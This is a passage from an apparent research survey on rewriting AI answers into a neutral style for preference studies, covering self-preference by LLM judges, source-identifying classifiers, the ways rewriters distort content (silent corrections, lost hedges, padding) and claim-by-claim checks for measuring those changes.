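The added "°C" is still the riskiest change, because the rewriter has to use knowledge about boiling water to choose the unit. If Answer B had said "roughly 194", adding "°F" would have made it correct, but a rater who saw only the number might have assumed Celsius and rejected it. Rule 5 arguably permits the addition, and the researchers can use the list of additions to decide whether they agree.

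The rewriter replaced most of Answer B's wording but kept nearly all of Answer A's sentences. It changes more in an answer that starts further from the target style, and each change can lose or add content, so a checker with little time should start with Answer B.

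## Does rewriting remove the cues that judges respond to?

Researchers can test whether a rewrite has removed stylistic cues by asking someone to identify the source of each rewritten answer, or by measuring whether a preference driven by style remains. Source identification is easier to score because the researchers know who wrote each answer, but a rewrite that passes this test can still fail the other. For example, a rater who can't tell which model wrote either of the boiling-water rewrites may still prefer the one without a hedge.

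A difference in style can also identify a model without affecting which answer raters prefer. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, found that Claude used common words such as "the" and "and" much less often than four rival models did. A computer program can use that difference to identify Claude's answers, but it seems unlikely to influence a rater's preference.

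People who can guess an answer's source don't necessarily favour that answer. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 people compared AI answers with real answers from an online platform. They judged the AI's direct answers less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons, yet preferred them in 60.4%. The researchers asked both questions in the same interface, so one judgment may have influenced the other.

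### Self-preference when both answers share a style

Self-preference gives researchers a style-related bias to measure before and after rewriting. The difficulty is that an LLM judge may choose its own answers because they really are better. *Beyond the Surface* handles this with a measure called the DBG score:

DBG score = share of comparisons the judge awards to its own answers − share a reference panel awards to those same answers

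If a judge picks its own answers 70% of the time and the panel picks them 68% of the time, the score is 2 points. The reasoning, which starts from the Bradley-Terry formula, treats the judge's score for its own answer as the answer's true quality plus a bonus. Subtracting the panel's verdict is meant to remove the quality and leave the bonus, which only works if the panel is roughly unbiased. The panel consisted of three other language models and agreed with human annotators on 74% of a sample of comparisons. One of the three, DeepSeek-V3, also did the rewriting, so the researchers left it off the panel for this experiment.

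Each judge compared its own answers to 500 prompts with those of a larger or smaller model from the same family. It did this with the original answers, and again after DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten both sides in an "attractive" style or a "humorous" one. The published win rates give these DBG scores, in percentage points:

| Judge | Original | Attractive | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.3 | 1.4 | −1.8 |
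| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.7 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 2.0 | −1.5 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.6 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.1 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8 | −3.5 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 2.0 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |

The humorous style brought all eight self-preference scores closer to zero. It cut the score from 2.0 to 1.2 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and from 8.4 to 5.9 for the other Qwen2.5-Instruct judge. The attractive style brought six of the eight scores closer to zero but moved those of both large Qwen judges further away. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's score rose from 2.0 to 5.8, so a shared style can apparently make self-preference worse.

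Most of these changes are too small to mean much individually. A fall from 2.0 to 1.2 points is four comparisons out of 500. The choice of panel can matter more. With DeepSeek-V3 still on the panel, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 0.3 on the same original answers, so removing DeepSeek-V3 changed its score by twice as much as the humorous rewrite did. The fall for Llama-3.1-8B, from 18.7 to about 7, is much harder to attribute to chance.

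Even that fall may not be entirely due to style. Before rewriting, the panel preferred Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's answers to those of a smaller model from the same family 68.9% of the time. After rewriting, this fell to 57.5% in the attractive style and 54.9% in the humorous one. The larger model may have owed part of its lead to better presentation. But DeepSeek-V3 may also have corrected some of the smaller model's mistakes while rewriting, or blurred real differences between the answers, and either change would give judges less reason to prefer one answer. As evidence that rewriting preserved content, the researchers plotted one model's answers by overall meaning and found that the original and rewritten sets largely overlapped. Changing a number in an answer from 96 to 90 would barely affect its position on such a plot.

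Both answers in each comparison were rewritten in the same style, but neither of the two styles was neutral. A humorous rewrite has to add jokes, and one answer may get a better joke than the other. The judge may then respond to something that neither model wrote. This is less likely with a plain style, but the experiment didn't include one, so it doesn't show whether neutral rewriting would have done better.

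Most judges still showed some self-preference in both styles, and the researchers suggest that content may be partly responsible. Mahbub and Feng likewise found that self-preference recovered when they neutralised style more completely.

### What a trained classifier can still detect

Sun and colleagues tested whether a classifier could tell which model wrote an answer. They trained it on 10,000 answers from each of five 2024 chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It identified the correct model for 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for guessing. They then had a separate model, such as GPT-4o mini, rewrite all the answers, and trained new classifiers on the rewritten versions.

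| Version of the answers | Correct source named |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Paraphrasing an answer once is unlikely to make it anonymous, because its source can remain detectable even when almost every sentence changes. Summarising hides the source much better, but it does so by leaving out content, and the classifier still did nearly three times as well as guessing.

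Shahriar, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2025) tested repeated rewriting in *The Erosion of LLM Signatures*. They took 846 computer science papers published between 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and had language models extract the problem that each paper addressed and propose their own solutions. A model then summarised each human and machine idea in three paragraphs. Four more rounds of rewriting followed, each producing a general paraphrase, a version for non-experts, a brief summary or a detailed technical account, with no form used twice in a row.

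At each stage, Shahriar and colleagues tested how well classifiers could distinguish human ideas from machine ones. They measured success with F1, a score that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. With two equally common classes, guessing scores about 50. The best classifier, which was also given the research problem, scored 92.3 after the first stage, then fell to 83.4, 70.9, 65.1 and 63.2.

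So five rounds removed most of the signal, and probably a good deal of content as well. The prompts told the models not to add, remove or alter any idea, but also to extract only the main idea, and one of the four forms was a summary for someone with "an extremely short time". The versions for non-experts were the hardest to classify, scoring about three points below the average, and Shahriar and colleagues think this is because they omit technical nuance. If they are right, rewriting in plain language hid the source partly by leaving out information a rater might need. A preference study would normally rewrite each answer once, which is closest to the first stage, where the classifier was still very accurate.

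These classifiers learned from hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, which a rater doesn't have, so they can easily succeed where people fail. The experts in the previous section, for example, scored 50% on the rewritten research proposals. A classifier's success shows that a cue is still in the text, but not that it sways anyone.

Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, looked for traces of the author's first language, which are subtler than signs of machine authorship. They trained two classifiers on 1,600 research abstracts, 200 from each of eight groups: American English, British English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The labels came from authors' names and affiliations, so some may be wrong. On other abstracts from 2015 or earlier, the classifiers identified the correct group 73% and 72% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

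Three language models then rewrote these abstracts using three prompts, ranging from proofreading to raising the text to the standard of a high-quality publication. No model classified text that it had rewritten. Accuracy fell to between 38% and 57%, depending on the rewriter and the classifier.

That looks like much more erasure than Sun and colleagues found, but they trained new classifiers on the rewritten text, while Utami and Sasano reused classifiers trained on ordinary abstracts. Those classifiers had learned which clues identified a Japanese or Italian author before rewriting, so if rewriting replaced these clues with others, they would miss the new ones. The fall in accuracy may therefore overstate how much of the trace disappeared.

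### Why some cues stay

Telling the rewriter to preserve content also preserves many of the habits that distinguish one source from another. These include the order of points, the choice of examples, the amount of detail and the opinions expressed, all of which are partly style and partly content.

Suppose someone asks two models how to start saving money. One begins with two paragraphs on why saving matters, uses a daily coffee as its example, and recommends paying off debts first. The other opens with "set up an automatic transfer" and gives three short steps. A rewriter can put both into plain sentences of the same length. But moving the transfer to the end, replacing the coffee with a bus fare or changing the advice about debts would change what the answer asserts or how a reader would follow it. A rater who likes responses that start with the advice will therefore still recognise the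 second one after rewriting.

Real models differ in similar ways. Sun and colleagues used a language model to describe how ChatGPT's answers differed from Claude's. In its descriptions, ChatGPT tended to set the scene and go into depth, while Claude started directly and kept to the essentials. These are only a model's descriptions, but they fit the classification results. The source remains easy to identify after a faithful paraphrase, which keeps the opening and the depth, but is much harder to identify after a one-paragraph summary, which removes much of the depth.

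Opinions pose a different problem because they remain after rewriting. A judge that agrees debts should come first will favour an answer that says so, however plainly the rewriter words it. The judge is responding to what the answer recommends, so this isn't a style bias, but its preference may have nothing to do with whether the recommendation is good.

Zhou and colleagues' shared frame would remove the differences in order and detail between the two savings answers, but the answers have no single disputed claim to put in it.

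### A neutral register is also a style

Plain prose has its own conventions, and language models follow their own version of them. In Utami and Sasano's experiment, models were told to improve abstracts, with no mention of dialect, and their rewrites moved towards American English as measured by a classifier. American authors had written 50 of the oldest abstracts, which numbered 400 in all. The classifier labelled 58 of these as American before Gemma rewrote them and roughly 180 afterwards. It recognised 56% of the British authors' abstracts as British before GPT-4o rewrote them and 11% afterwards.

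Rewriting can also change what kind of person seems to have written a text. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that after a language model rewrote texts, classifiers more often guessed that the writers were older and had stronger moral concerns. If rewriting makes both answers sound equally older and more serious, neither gains a direct advantage. But that voice may suit one answer's content better, as it would suit a warning about tax penalties better than a suggestion for a surprise party.

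An answer that starts close to the target register, as Answer A did, also needs fewer changes, so the rewriter is less likely to damage it. Raters would plausibly reward this, but the drift towards American English shows only how the rewriters tended to change a text, because nobody in that study was asked to choose the better of two abstracts.

### Rewriting the same pair into two styles

Rewriting the same text in two registers is one way to find out whether the choice of register favours anyone. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) describes a similar design for complaints that a language model decides. It uses 500 complaints, each written in 36 ways associated with different personas. One arm leaves the complaints unchanged, and another rewrites them in a plain, polite, chronological style. A third rewrites each complaint in three styles (plain, formal business and simple everyday),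 gets a separate decision on each version, and averages the outcomes.

The design also includes a check that the decisions still depend on the facts. The researchers make stronger and weaker versions of some complaints, and compare how far apart the outcomes are with and without rewriting:

retention = (strong − weak, after rewriting) ÷ (strong − weak, without rewriting)

If the stronger facts raised the outcome by 2 points before rewriting and 1.5 points after, retention would be 75%. This check is needed because a rewriter could remove every effect of style by making all complaints sound equally weak.

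For pairwise comparisons, researchers could rewrite both answers in a plain style and again in a formal one, then have different raters judge each version of the pair. If raters respond only to content, the same answer should usually win both times. Raters also disagree with each other, so the researchers need a second group to judge the plain version and show how often the winner changes when the style doesn't. Suppose that, out of 200 pairs, the winner changes in 24 when only the raters change and in 40 when the style changes too. The extra 16 pairs, or 8%, are an estimate of how often the style changes the winner. If those changes tend to favour the answer that was originally closer to the style used in the rewrite, that style is not neutral between the two answers.

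For example, making Answer B more formal could change the result. Its plain version has "roughly 90 °C", which a rater might take for a guess. A formal rewrite would probably use "approximately 90 °C", which means the same but sounds like a measurement.

The results in *Beyond the Surface* allow a rough version of this test, because DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the same pairs of answers in two uniform styles. The reference panel preferred Qwen2.5-72B's answers to Qwen2.5-7B's 49.7% of the time in the attractive style and 53.8% in the humorous one, so the overall winner changed with the style, but only narrowly. The gap is about 20 verdicts out of 500, though more verdicts may have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out. For the other three pairs of models, the gap was between 1.4 and 2.9 points. *Beyond the Surface* doesn't report a second rewrite in the same style, so some of the difference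 may come from variation in DeepSeek-V3's rewriting rather than from the styles.

The test can't detect a cue that survives in both styles. If raters choose "96 °C" because it is stated without a hedge, they can choose it in both plain and formal prose, and the two results will agree.

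## What content does the rewriting change or lose?

A rewriter told to change only an answer's style may also change its claims. Rewriting the boiling-water answers could change their claims in at least seven ways.

| Distortion | Original | Faulty rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure corrected | A: "Water boils at 96 °C." | "Water boils at 90 °C." |
| New error introduced | B: "roughly 90" | "The boiling point falls by roughly 90 °C." |
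| Qualification dropped | B: "it varies a bit with teh weather" | (missing) |
| Confidence raised or lowered | B: "roughly 90"; A: "96 °C" | "exactly 90 °C"; "around 96 °C" |
| Detail cut to meet a length limit | A: "The lower air pressure reduces the boiling point." | (missing) |
| Content added to fill a length limit | B: "roughly 90" | "Water boils at roughly 90 °C because the air pressure is lower." |
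| Emphasis moved | B: "roughly 90, it varies a bit with teh weather" | "The boiling point varies with the weather, but it is roughly 90 °C." |

These changes overlap. For example, deleting "roughly" both drops a qualification and raises the stated confidence. Separating them is still useful because they tend to affect different answers. Rewriting can correct only wrong answers, and it is most likely to pad short ones.

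### Silent correction

Suppose the rewriter corrects a figure in Answer A from 96 to 90 and changes nothing else. The rater now sees two answers with the right figure, but only A explains why water boils at a lower temperature at high altitude. The rater can reasonably choose A, and the researchers will then record a win for a model that got the figure wrong.

Attaching the label to the original answers gives the reward model an example in which a bold "96 °C" beat the correct figure. If the label is attached to the rewrites instead, the 96 never reaches the reward model, but the comparison still counts in favor of the wrong model in any ranking of the two.

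Silent correction, in which the rewriter fixes an error without flagging it, is especially dangerous because the result looks fine. Most other distortions make an answer worse or stranger, so somebody may notice them. A corrected answer is better than the original, and raters may well agree about it, in which case a filter that discards pairs they disagree on will keep this one. Someone who checks only the rewrite's facts will also approve it, since finding the change requires comparing the rewrite with the original.

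A more capable rewriter won't necessarily solve this. It may be better at following an instruction not to correct mistakes, but it will also detect more of them.

There seems to be no published count of how often language models correct factual or mathematical errors when told only to rephrase. The evidence is indirect and mostly shows that researchers expect the problem. In *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models transcribe handwritten homework from a university circuits course so that another model could grade it. About 28% of the students' solutions were wrong, and a transcription that fixed a student's algebra could earn the student undeserved marks. The researchers therefore told the models to preserve errors and not to correct the mathematics. They sorted transcription errors into categories such as misread symbols and misread diagrams, but had no separate category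 for corrections.

*Judging by the Cover* (2026) gives examples of false statements becoming true. The paper addresses truthfulness tests in which the wording can give away the false answer. To prevent this, a model had to write false answers in a set style, with exactly two negations and one hedge. The prompt included a warning that a false text could become true, with examples of such failures. In one, the supposedly false answer to whether ostriches bury their heads in sand correctly said that they don't.

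The required negations may explain these failures better than any tendency to fix mistakes, since denying a myth produces a true statement. But the failures show that a style requirement can change whether an answer is true.

### New errors

Answer B is a fragment, so a rewriter has to supply a verb and perhaps a preposition. If the rewriter wrote that the boiling point falls "by" roughly 90 °C instead of "to" roughly 90 °C, the sentence would mean that water boils at about 10 °C.

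Real paraphrases contain errors this small. *Say It Another Way* (2025) lists some that human annotators agreed on. In one, a GPT model changing the prepositions in a sentence turned "the family with young kids" into "the family alongside young kids", so the children seem to belong to someone else.

A failed paraphrase of a single sentence often keeps its meaning. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT had to make particular kinds of change to a sentence. Only 17% of its failed attempts altered the meaning. That figure excludes successful attempts, so it isn't the error rate for paraphrasing in general. Even a low error rate would add up over a long answer. If 2% of rewritten sentences changed their meaning, independently of one another, a 20-sentence answer would have about a one-in-three chance of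 containing at least one.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested much heavier editing in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. They had 19 models make a complex change to a document and then undo it. In one task, the models split a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense and then merged them. After one round trip, the three best models' documents scored between 94% and 97% for similarity to the originals. If both steps did equal damage, each lowered the similarity score by between about 1.6% and 3%.

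Laban and colleagues describe the errors as "sparse but severe". The strongest models mostly altered content instead of deleting it, which makes the errors harder to find because a changed figure leaves no gap in the text. Error rates for neutral rewriting are probably lower, because paraphrasing a chat answer is much less demanding than these tasks and most answers are shorter than the documents used.

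A model that is correcting text can also introduce errors into text that was already correct. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) studied models that correct automatic speech transcripts. Without access to the audio, Gemini 2.5 Flash introduced errors into between 13% and 32% of the transcripts that were already correct. The overall error rate did not show this, presumably because it combined these new errors with the model's fixes to other transcripts. Giving the model the audio prevented most of the damage.

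Those percentages don't apply directly to a neutral rewriter, which isn't supposed to look for mistakes. But the hidden damage is a good reason to count changes to right and wrong answers separately. If a rewriter corrected ten wrong answers and introduced errors into ten right ones, the total number of wrong answers would stay the same, but twenty answers would be unfit for comparison.

### Lost qualifications

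A qualification limits a claim to particular conditions, people or times. Answer A's title contains one, "at 3,000 m". A rewriter that deleted the title as decoration would leave a claim that water boils at 96 °C everywhere.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured how often language models broaden claims in this way. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether the summaries turned results about a stated share of patients into claims about patients in general, past-tense results into present-tense ones, or findings into recommendations. The originals served as the baseline because they could contain such broad conclusions too.

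Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When the prompt simply asked for a summary, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries contained one, compared with 89 of Llama 3.3 70B's and 31 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. None of the three Claude models tested differed significantly from the originals. Across all the models and abstracts, the odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in the summaries as in the originals.

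Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made the results worse overall. DeepSeek's number rose from 46 to 87, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. So a general demand for accuracy is a poor safeguard. An instruction that names what to keep, such as quantities, tense and words like "roughly", might work better, but Peters and Chin-Yee didn't test one. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, did help. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7.

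Unlike a paraphrase, a summary has to leave something out, and qualifications are easy to cut because the sentence still makes sense without them. Some of the changes that Peters and Chin-Yee counted were also slight, such as "reduces" in place of "reduced", which many readers would hardly notice. Their figures are therefore better evidence of what models tend to discard than of how often they would discard it in a neutral rewrite.

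But the need to shorten a text doesn't fully explain why models broaden its conclusions, because experts who summarize the same research broaden them less often. Peters and Chin-Yee also examined 100 medical articles that experts had summarized for *NEJM Journal Watch*, which digests research for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how broadly they stated conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of the same articles as in the experts'.

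The distinction between neutral rewriting and summarising also weakens when the rewrite has a strict word limit. A rewriter that has to cut 180 words to 90 is summarising, even if the task is described as rewriting.

### Hedges and stated confidence

One way to separate informative hedges from habitual ones is to check whether they are calibrated, meaning that the confidence they express matches how often such claims are right. If a model's "probably" claims are true less often than its unhedged claims, the word is informative and belongs to the content. A habitual hedge appears regardless of how sure the model should be. If a model ends every answer with "results may vary", a rewriter can delete the phrase without losing information.

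A single answer rarely shows whether a hedge is informative or just a habit. Answer B's "roughly" fits the physics, but a model that put "roughly" before every number would have produced the same text. Researchers could settle this beforehand by checking, in a few hundred answers from each model, whether hedged claims are wrong more often than unhedged ones. For words like "roughly", they would also need to check whether the hedged figures are less exact.

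Without that information, keeping every hedge seems safer. Raters may then mistake an empty hedge for inaccuracy, as crowd workers seem to have done in a study by Hosking and colleagues. But deleting a calibrated hedge changes what the answer claims, which is a more serious failure in a method meant to compare content.

A rewriter can also add caution. One that prefers measured prose might change Answer A's "96 °C" to "around 96 °C", which makes the mistake look more forgivable. If the specification required all answers to sound equally confident, the rater could not credit Answer B for being suitably careful or mark Answer A down for being confidently wrong.

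*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an edit for grammar that removed a hedge. The study used 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student revised their essay after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with prompts for five kinds of revision: general improvement, minimal edits, grammar only, completion and expansion.

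One student argued that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude Haiku's grammar edit dropped "perhaps". It also reversed the student's reason, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that the reason was supposed to support.

The expert's comments may have contributed, because they could concern claims and evidence as well as wording. A model given those comments and told to fix only the grammar has conflicting instructions. A neutral rewriter shouldn't receive advice on improving the argument.

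### Cutting and padding

The essays also show that models can cut detail even when the prompt sets no word limit. One student supported self-driving cars after listing four objections, including the effect on other industries and situations in which the car couldn't make a decision. GPT-5 mini's general revision replaced these objections with a statement that the technology was imperfect and needed development and regulation. The prompt asked for a better essay, so the model had more freedom than a neutral rewriter would. Still, the revision reads smoothly, and someone who hadn't seen the original wouldn't know that the objections had been removed.

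In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) noticed that language models sometimes added substance to peer reviews while polishing them. They were studying whether software could enforce a rule, used by some scientific conferences, that lets reviewers use models to polish their prose but not to supply the substance of a review. The original reviews came from conferences held between 2013 and 2017, so no chat model had helped to write them.

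To check for additions on a large scale, the researchers had an LLM, Google's Gemini, compare each original review with its polished version and judge whether the polished one added any technical information. Summaries of the paper did not count, since a model might expand those for completeness.

Two of the researchers independently labelled 50 pairs and settled disagreements by discussion. Gemini matched the agreed labels 88% of the time. It had answered "yes" for half of those pairs and "no" for the other half, so this accuracy may not hold where additions are much rarer.

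Saha and colleagues found that three features of the prompt encouraged additions:

- The prompt included the paper under review.
- It did not explicitly tell the model to preserve the technical content.
- It set a word limit above the length of the original review.

The word limit had this effect because models tended to write up to it. In neutral rewriting, this puts the shorter answer of a pair at risk of gaining content. Answer B has only nine words, so a rewriter with a fifteen-word limit could add a reason from physics, and the rater would then credit Answer B's author with an explanation it never gave.

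In one published example, a human's review of a paper was polished using a prompt that didn't include an instruction to preserve content. The polished review asked for more detailed experiments and called one of the paper's technical choices somewhat arbitrary. Neither point appears in the passage of the original review printed alongside it. The human reviewer had said that some results looked good, but admitted to not being an expert in the area.

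Better prompts seem to help. For their main dataset, the researchers did not show the models the reviewed paper, told them to preserve content, and discarded any polished review more than 1.25 times as long as the original. Commercial detectors still classed about 3% of these reviews as fully machine-written. The researchers read those reviews and found that new technical content was not the reason. This is encouraging because reviews with additions had been more likely to trigger one of the detectors. But the researchers read only the flagged reviews and checked only for additions, so they could have missed polished reviews that dropped a criticism or corrected a mistake.

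### Moved emphasis

A rewrite can keep every fact and still change how the reader understands them. *Say It Another Way* includes a sentence about a slow day at a crisis centre, with only two people coming in. A GPT model's paraphrase said that only two people came in, "making it" a slow day, which turned a description of the day into a statement of cause.

Putting the weather first in Answer B is a similar change. The answer now opens with a complication and may seem evasive, although it still contains the same two claims.

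Emphasis is difficult to count, but Abdulhai and colleagues measured how far each essay's overall meaning shifted during revision. They plotted the essays as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The students' own revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction. Completing and expanding the essays produced the largest shifts, but the researchers also found worrying shifts after minimal and grammar-only edits.

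An embedding partly reflects wording, so some of this movement may be a change of style. Even when the models were prompted to make minimal edits, their rewrites had 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns than the students' drafts. The plots don't show how many claims changed. Measuring that would require comparing individual claims, and the published before-and-after passages are only examples.

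Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to a language model. Among those who used it heavily, the share of essays that took neither side was 69% higher than among people without access. This is weaker evidence about rewriting because the model generated much of the text. Participants also chose how much to use it, and those with no strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write.

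### Noise and bias

A rewriter's random mistakes add noise to the labels, which researchers can offset by collecting more comparisons. But if the rewriter distorts one kind of answer more than another, it biases the labels, and collecting more comparisons doesn't remove that bias.

A rewriter that treats both models' answers alike can still bias the comparison, because the model that hedges more loses more of its content. Suppose one model includes a single hedge in 50 of its 100 answers, and another does so in 5 of its 100. A rewriter that drops one hedge in five, whichever model wrote it, will alter about ten of the first model's answers and one of the second's.

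Corrections and new errors create a similar problem. Let e be the share of a model's answers that are wrong, f the share of wrong answers that the rewriter corrects, and b the share of right answers that it breaks. After rewriting, the share of wrong answers is

e(1 − f) + (1 − e)b = b + e(1 − f − b)

The difference between two models' error rates therefore shrinks to (1 − f − b) times its original size, as long as f and b are the same for both. Suppose one model is wrong 30% of the time and the other 10%, and the rewriter corrects half of the wrong answers (f = 0.5) and breaks 5% of the right ones (b = 0.05). The error rates become 18.5% and 9.5%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 9. The comparison still favors the better model but understates its lead.

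f will probably differ between models. A rewriter can correct only the mistakes it can detect, so a model that gets well-known facts wrong will have more of its mistakes corrected than one that makes the same number of mistakes on obscure subjects. If the rewriter and one of the competing models learned the same false claim, the rewriter will leave that claim unchanged.

Rewrites that shift meaning in the same direction can also favour one side of an argument. Abdulhai and colleagues found that the models' revisions tended to move the essays towards support for self-driving cars. If two answers took opposite sides on self-driving cars, such a rewriter could strengthen one and muddle the other. After revision, the essay by the student who thought America wasn't ready gave a reason that contradicted its conclusion, and a rater would have good grounds for marking it down.

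## How can the changes made by a rewrite be measured?

A low similarity score between a rewrite and the original may only mean that the rewriter did its job, since a neutral rewrite is supposed to look different. Measuring similarity by word overlap can even score a corrupted claim far higher than a faithful one. Suppose a rewriter changes Answer A's "Water boils at 96 °C" to "Water boils at 90 °C". Four of the five words stay the same. When it faithfully expands Answer B's "roughly 90" to "At 3,000 metres, water boils at roughly 90 °C", only two of the nine words come from the original.

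### Similarity scores

In *Mind the Style Gap*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) tested how well eight automatic measures match human judgments of content preservation. They suspected that existing test data made the measures look more accurate than they were. In those data, good rewrites probably stayed close to the original wording while bad ones strayed from it, so a measure that only compared wording could match human judgments without detecting whether the content was preserved. The figures below come from the paper's first version, *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*.

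To break this link, the researchers built a test set of 500 rewrites, two for each original sentence. One rewrite changes the style a lot but keeps the content. The other stays closer to the original wording but swaps, drops or invents a key piece of information. For example, one task was to make a headline about the president of China having lunch with the Brazilian president more positive. In the first rewrite, the presidents strengthen important ties over lunch, though this arguably adds a new claim. In the second, the Chinese president enjoys lunch with the Brazilian first lady. GPT-4o-mini generated 400 of the rewrites, and the researchers wrote the other 100 by hand. Three people rated how well each rewrite preserved the content on a five-point scale, and they largely agreed.

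The table shows each measure's correlation with the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The middle column shows the average correlation across five older datasets.

| Measure | Older data | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (shared runs of words) | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| BERTScore (word-by-word similarity of meaning) | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Embedding similarity of whole sentences | 0.62 | 0.01 |
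| BLEURT (a model trained to rate similarity) | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| QuestEval (do both texts answer the same questions?) | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Likelihood method, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 as an LLM judge | 0.64 | 0.82 |

Only the last two measures account for the intended change of style. The first five all did poorly on the new data. The LLM judge's prompt named the target style and asked how well the rewrite preserved everything else. The first version describes this judge as a 70-billion-parameter model, but its appendix names an 8-billion one. The size may matter, because the published abstract reports that the likelihood method agreed with people better than a prompted judge of similar size did.

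Pauli and colleagues designed the likelihood method themselves. A language model reads the original and estimates how probable each word of the rewrite would be under three instructions: restyle the sentence, paraphrase it, or repeat it. The score uses the highest of the three probabilities for each word:

content score = average over words of log max(p_restyle, p_paraphrase, p_repeat)

A word that is improbable under all three instructions has probably changed the content. If a rewrite changes "96 °C" to "90 °C", the model should give "90" a low probability under each instruction. The method seems less suited to detecting omissions, since it scores only the words in the rewrite. Omitting "roughly" can affect the score only by making the words that follow less probable.

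The new test set is deliberately difficult. Its planted errors come with lighter changes of style, so any measure that gives higher scores to similar wording is bound to perform poorly. The results show that these measures can fail, but not how often they would fail on ordinary rewrites. But neutral rewriting can easily produce the same combination of a changed fact and a light change of style. For example, Answer A is already close to the target style, so a rewrite that corrects its figure would change little else.

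An LLM judge may also do worse on longer texts. Its correlation of 0.82 accounts for about 67% of the variation in the human ratings, but those ratings were of single sentences. For whole documents, Laban and colleagues found that general-purpose similarity measures, including an LLM judge based on GPT 5.4, accounted for at most 25% of the variation in the score they had developed. They computed that score by breaking each document into parts. For a recipe, a program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips from both versions and compares them. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, while changing it to 0.2 kg has no effect.

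Each of 52 kinds of document needed its own comparison. Answers to open questions lack the fixed structure of those documents, and the nearest equivalent is a list of claims.

### Checking claim by claim

In a claim-by-claim check, the checker splits the original and the rewrite into single claims, matches the two lists, and counts the claims that the rewriter dropped, added, altered or corrected.

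Language models can do much of the measuring. In *MaxIM* (2026), a study of summarisation, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite splits a passage into complete sentences that each state one fact and make sense alone, with nouns in place of pronouns. Another model, such as GPT-4.1, then checks whether the source entails each sentence, meaning the sentence must be true if the source is.

A check on a rewrite has to test entailment in both directions. If the rewriter turns "roughly 90" into "90", the rewrite entails the original, because exactly 90 is also roughly 90, so a search for lost claims finds nothing wrong. Testing whether the original entails the rewrite reveals the added precision. But that test misses the change if the rewriter softens "96 °C" to "around 96 °C", which is detected only by testing whether the rewrite entails the original.

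Now suppose a careless rewriter produces these versions of the boiling-water answers:

> A: At 3,000 metres, water boils at 90 °C. The lower air pressure reduces the boiling point.

> B: At 3,000 metres, water boils at 90 °C because the air pressure is lower.

| Claim in the original | Claim in the rewrite | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A: At 3,000 m, water boils at 96 °C | At 3,000 m, water boils at 90 °C | Corrected |
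| A: Lower air pressure reduces the boiling point | Same | Kept |
| B: At 3,000 m, water boils at roughly 90 °C | At 3,000 m, water boils at 90 °C | Altered |
| B: The temperature varies a bit with the weather | (missing) | Dropped |
| (missing) | B: Lower air pressure is the reason | Added |

The rewriter kept only one of the four original claims. The two answers now agree on the figure and on the reason for it, so a rater has almost nothing left to judge.

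An altered claim counts as "corrected" if the change made a wrong claim right, so only someone who knows the right answer can apply that label. It is safer to match the lists of claims from the original and the rewrite before checking which claims are true, because checking only the rewrite's facts would miss an error it had silently corrected.

Quicker checks can find some of these changes. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports four measures for 91,953 pairs of original and rewritten abstracts: embedding similarity, the ratio of the two lengths, and the shares of the original's numerals and capitalised terms that reappeared in the rewrite. Answer A contains the numerals 3,000 and 96, and only the first survives the careless rewrite, so the rewrite scores 50% for numerals and somebody would look at it. Answer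 B's one numeral, 90, survives, so its rewrite scores 100% despite having three faults. Such checks are good for choosing which rewrites to examine first, but they can't show that a rewrite is free of faults.

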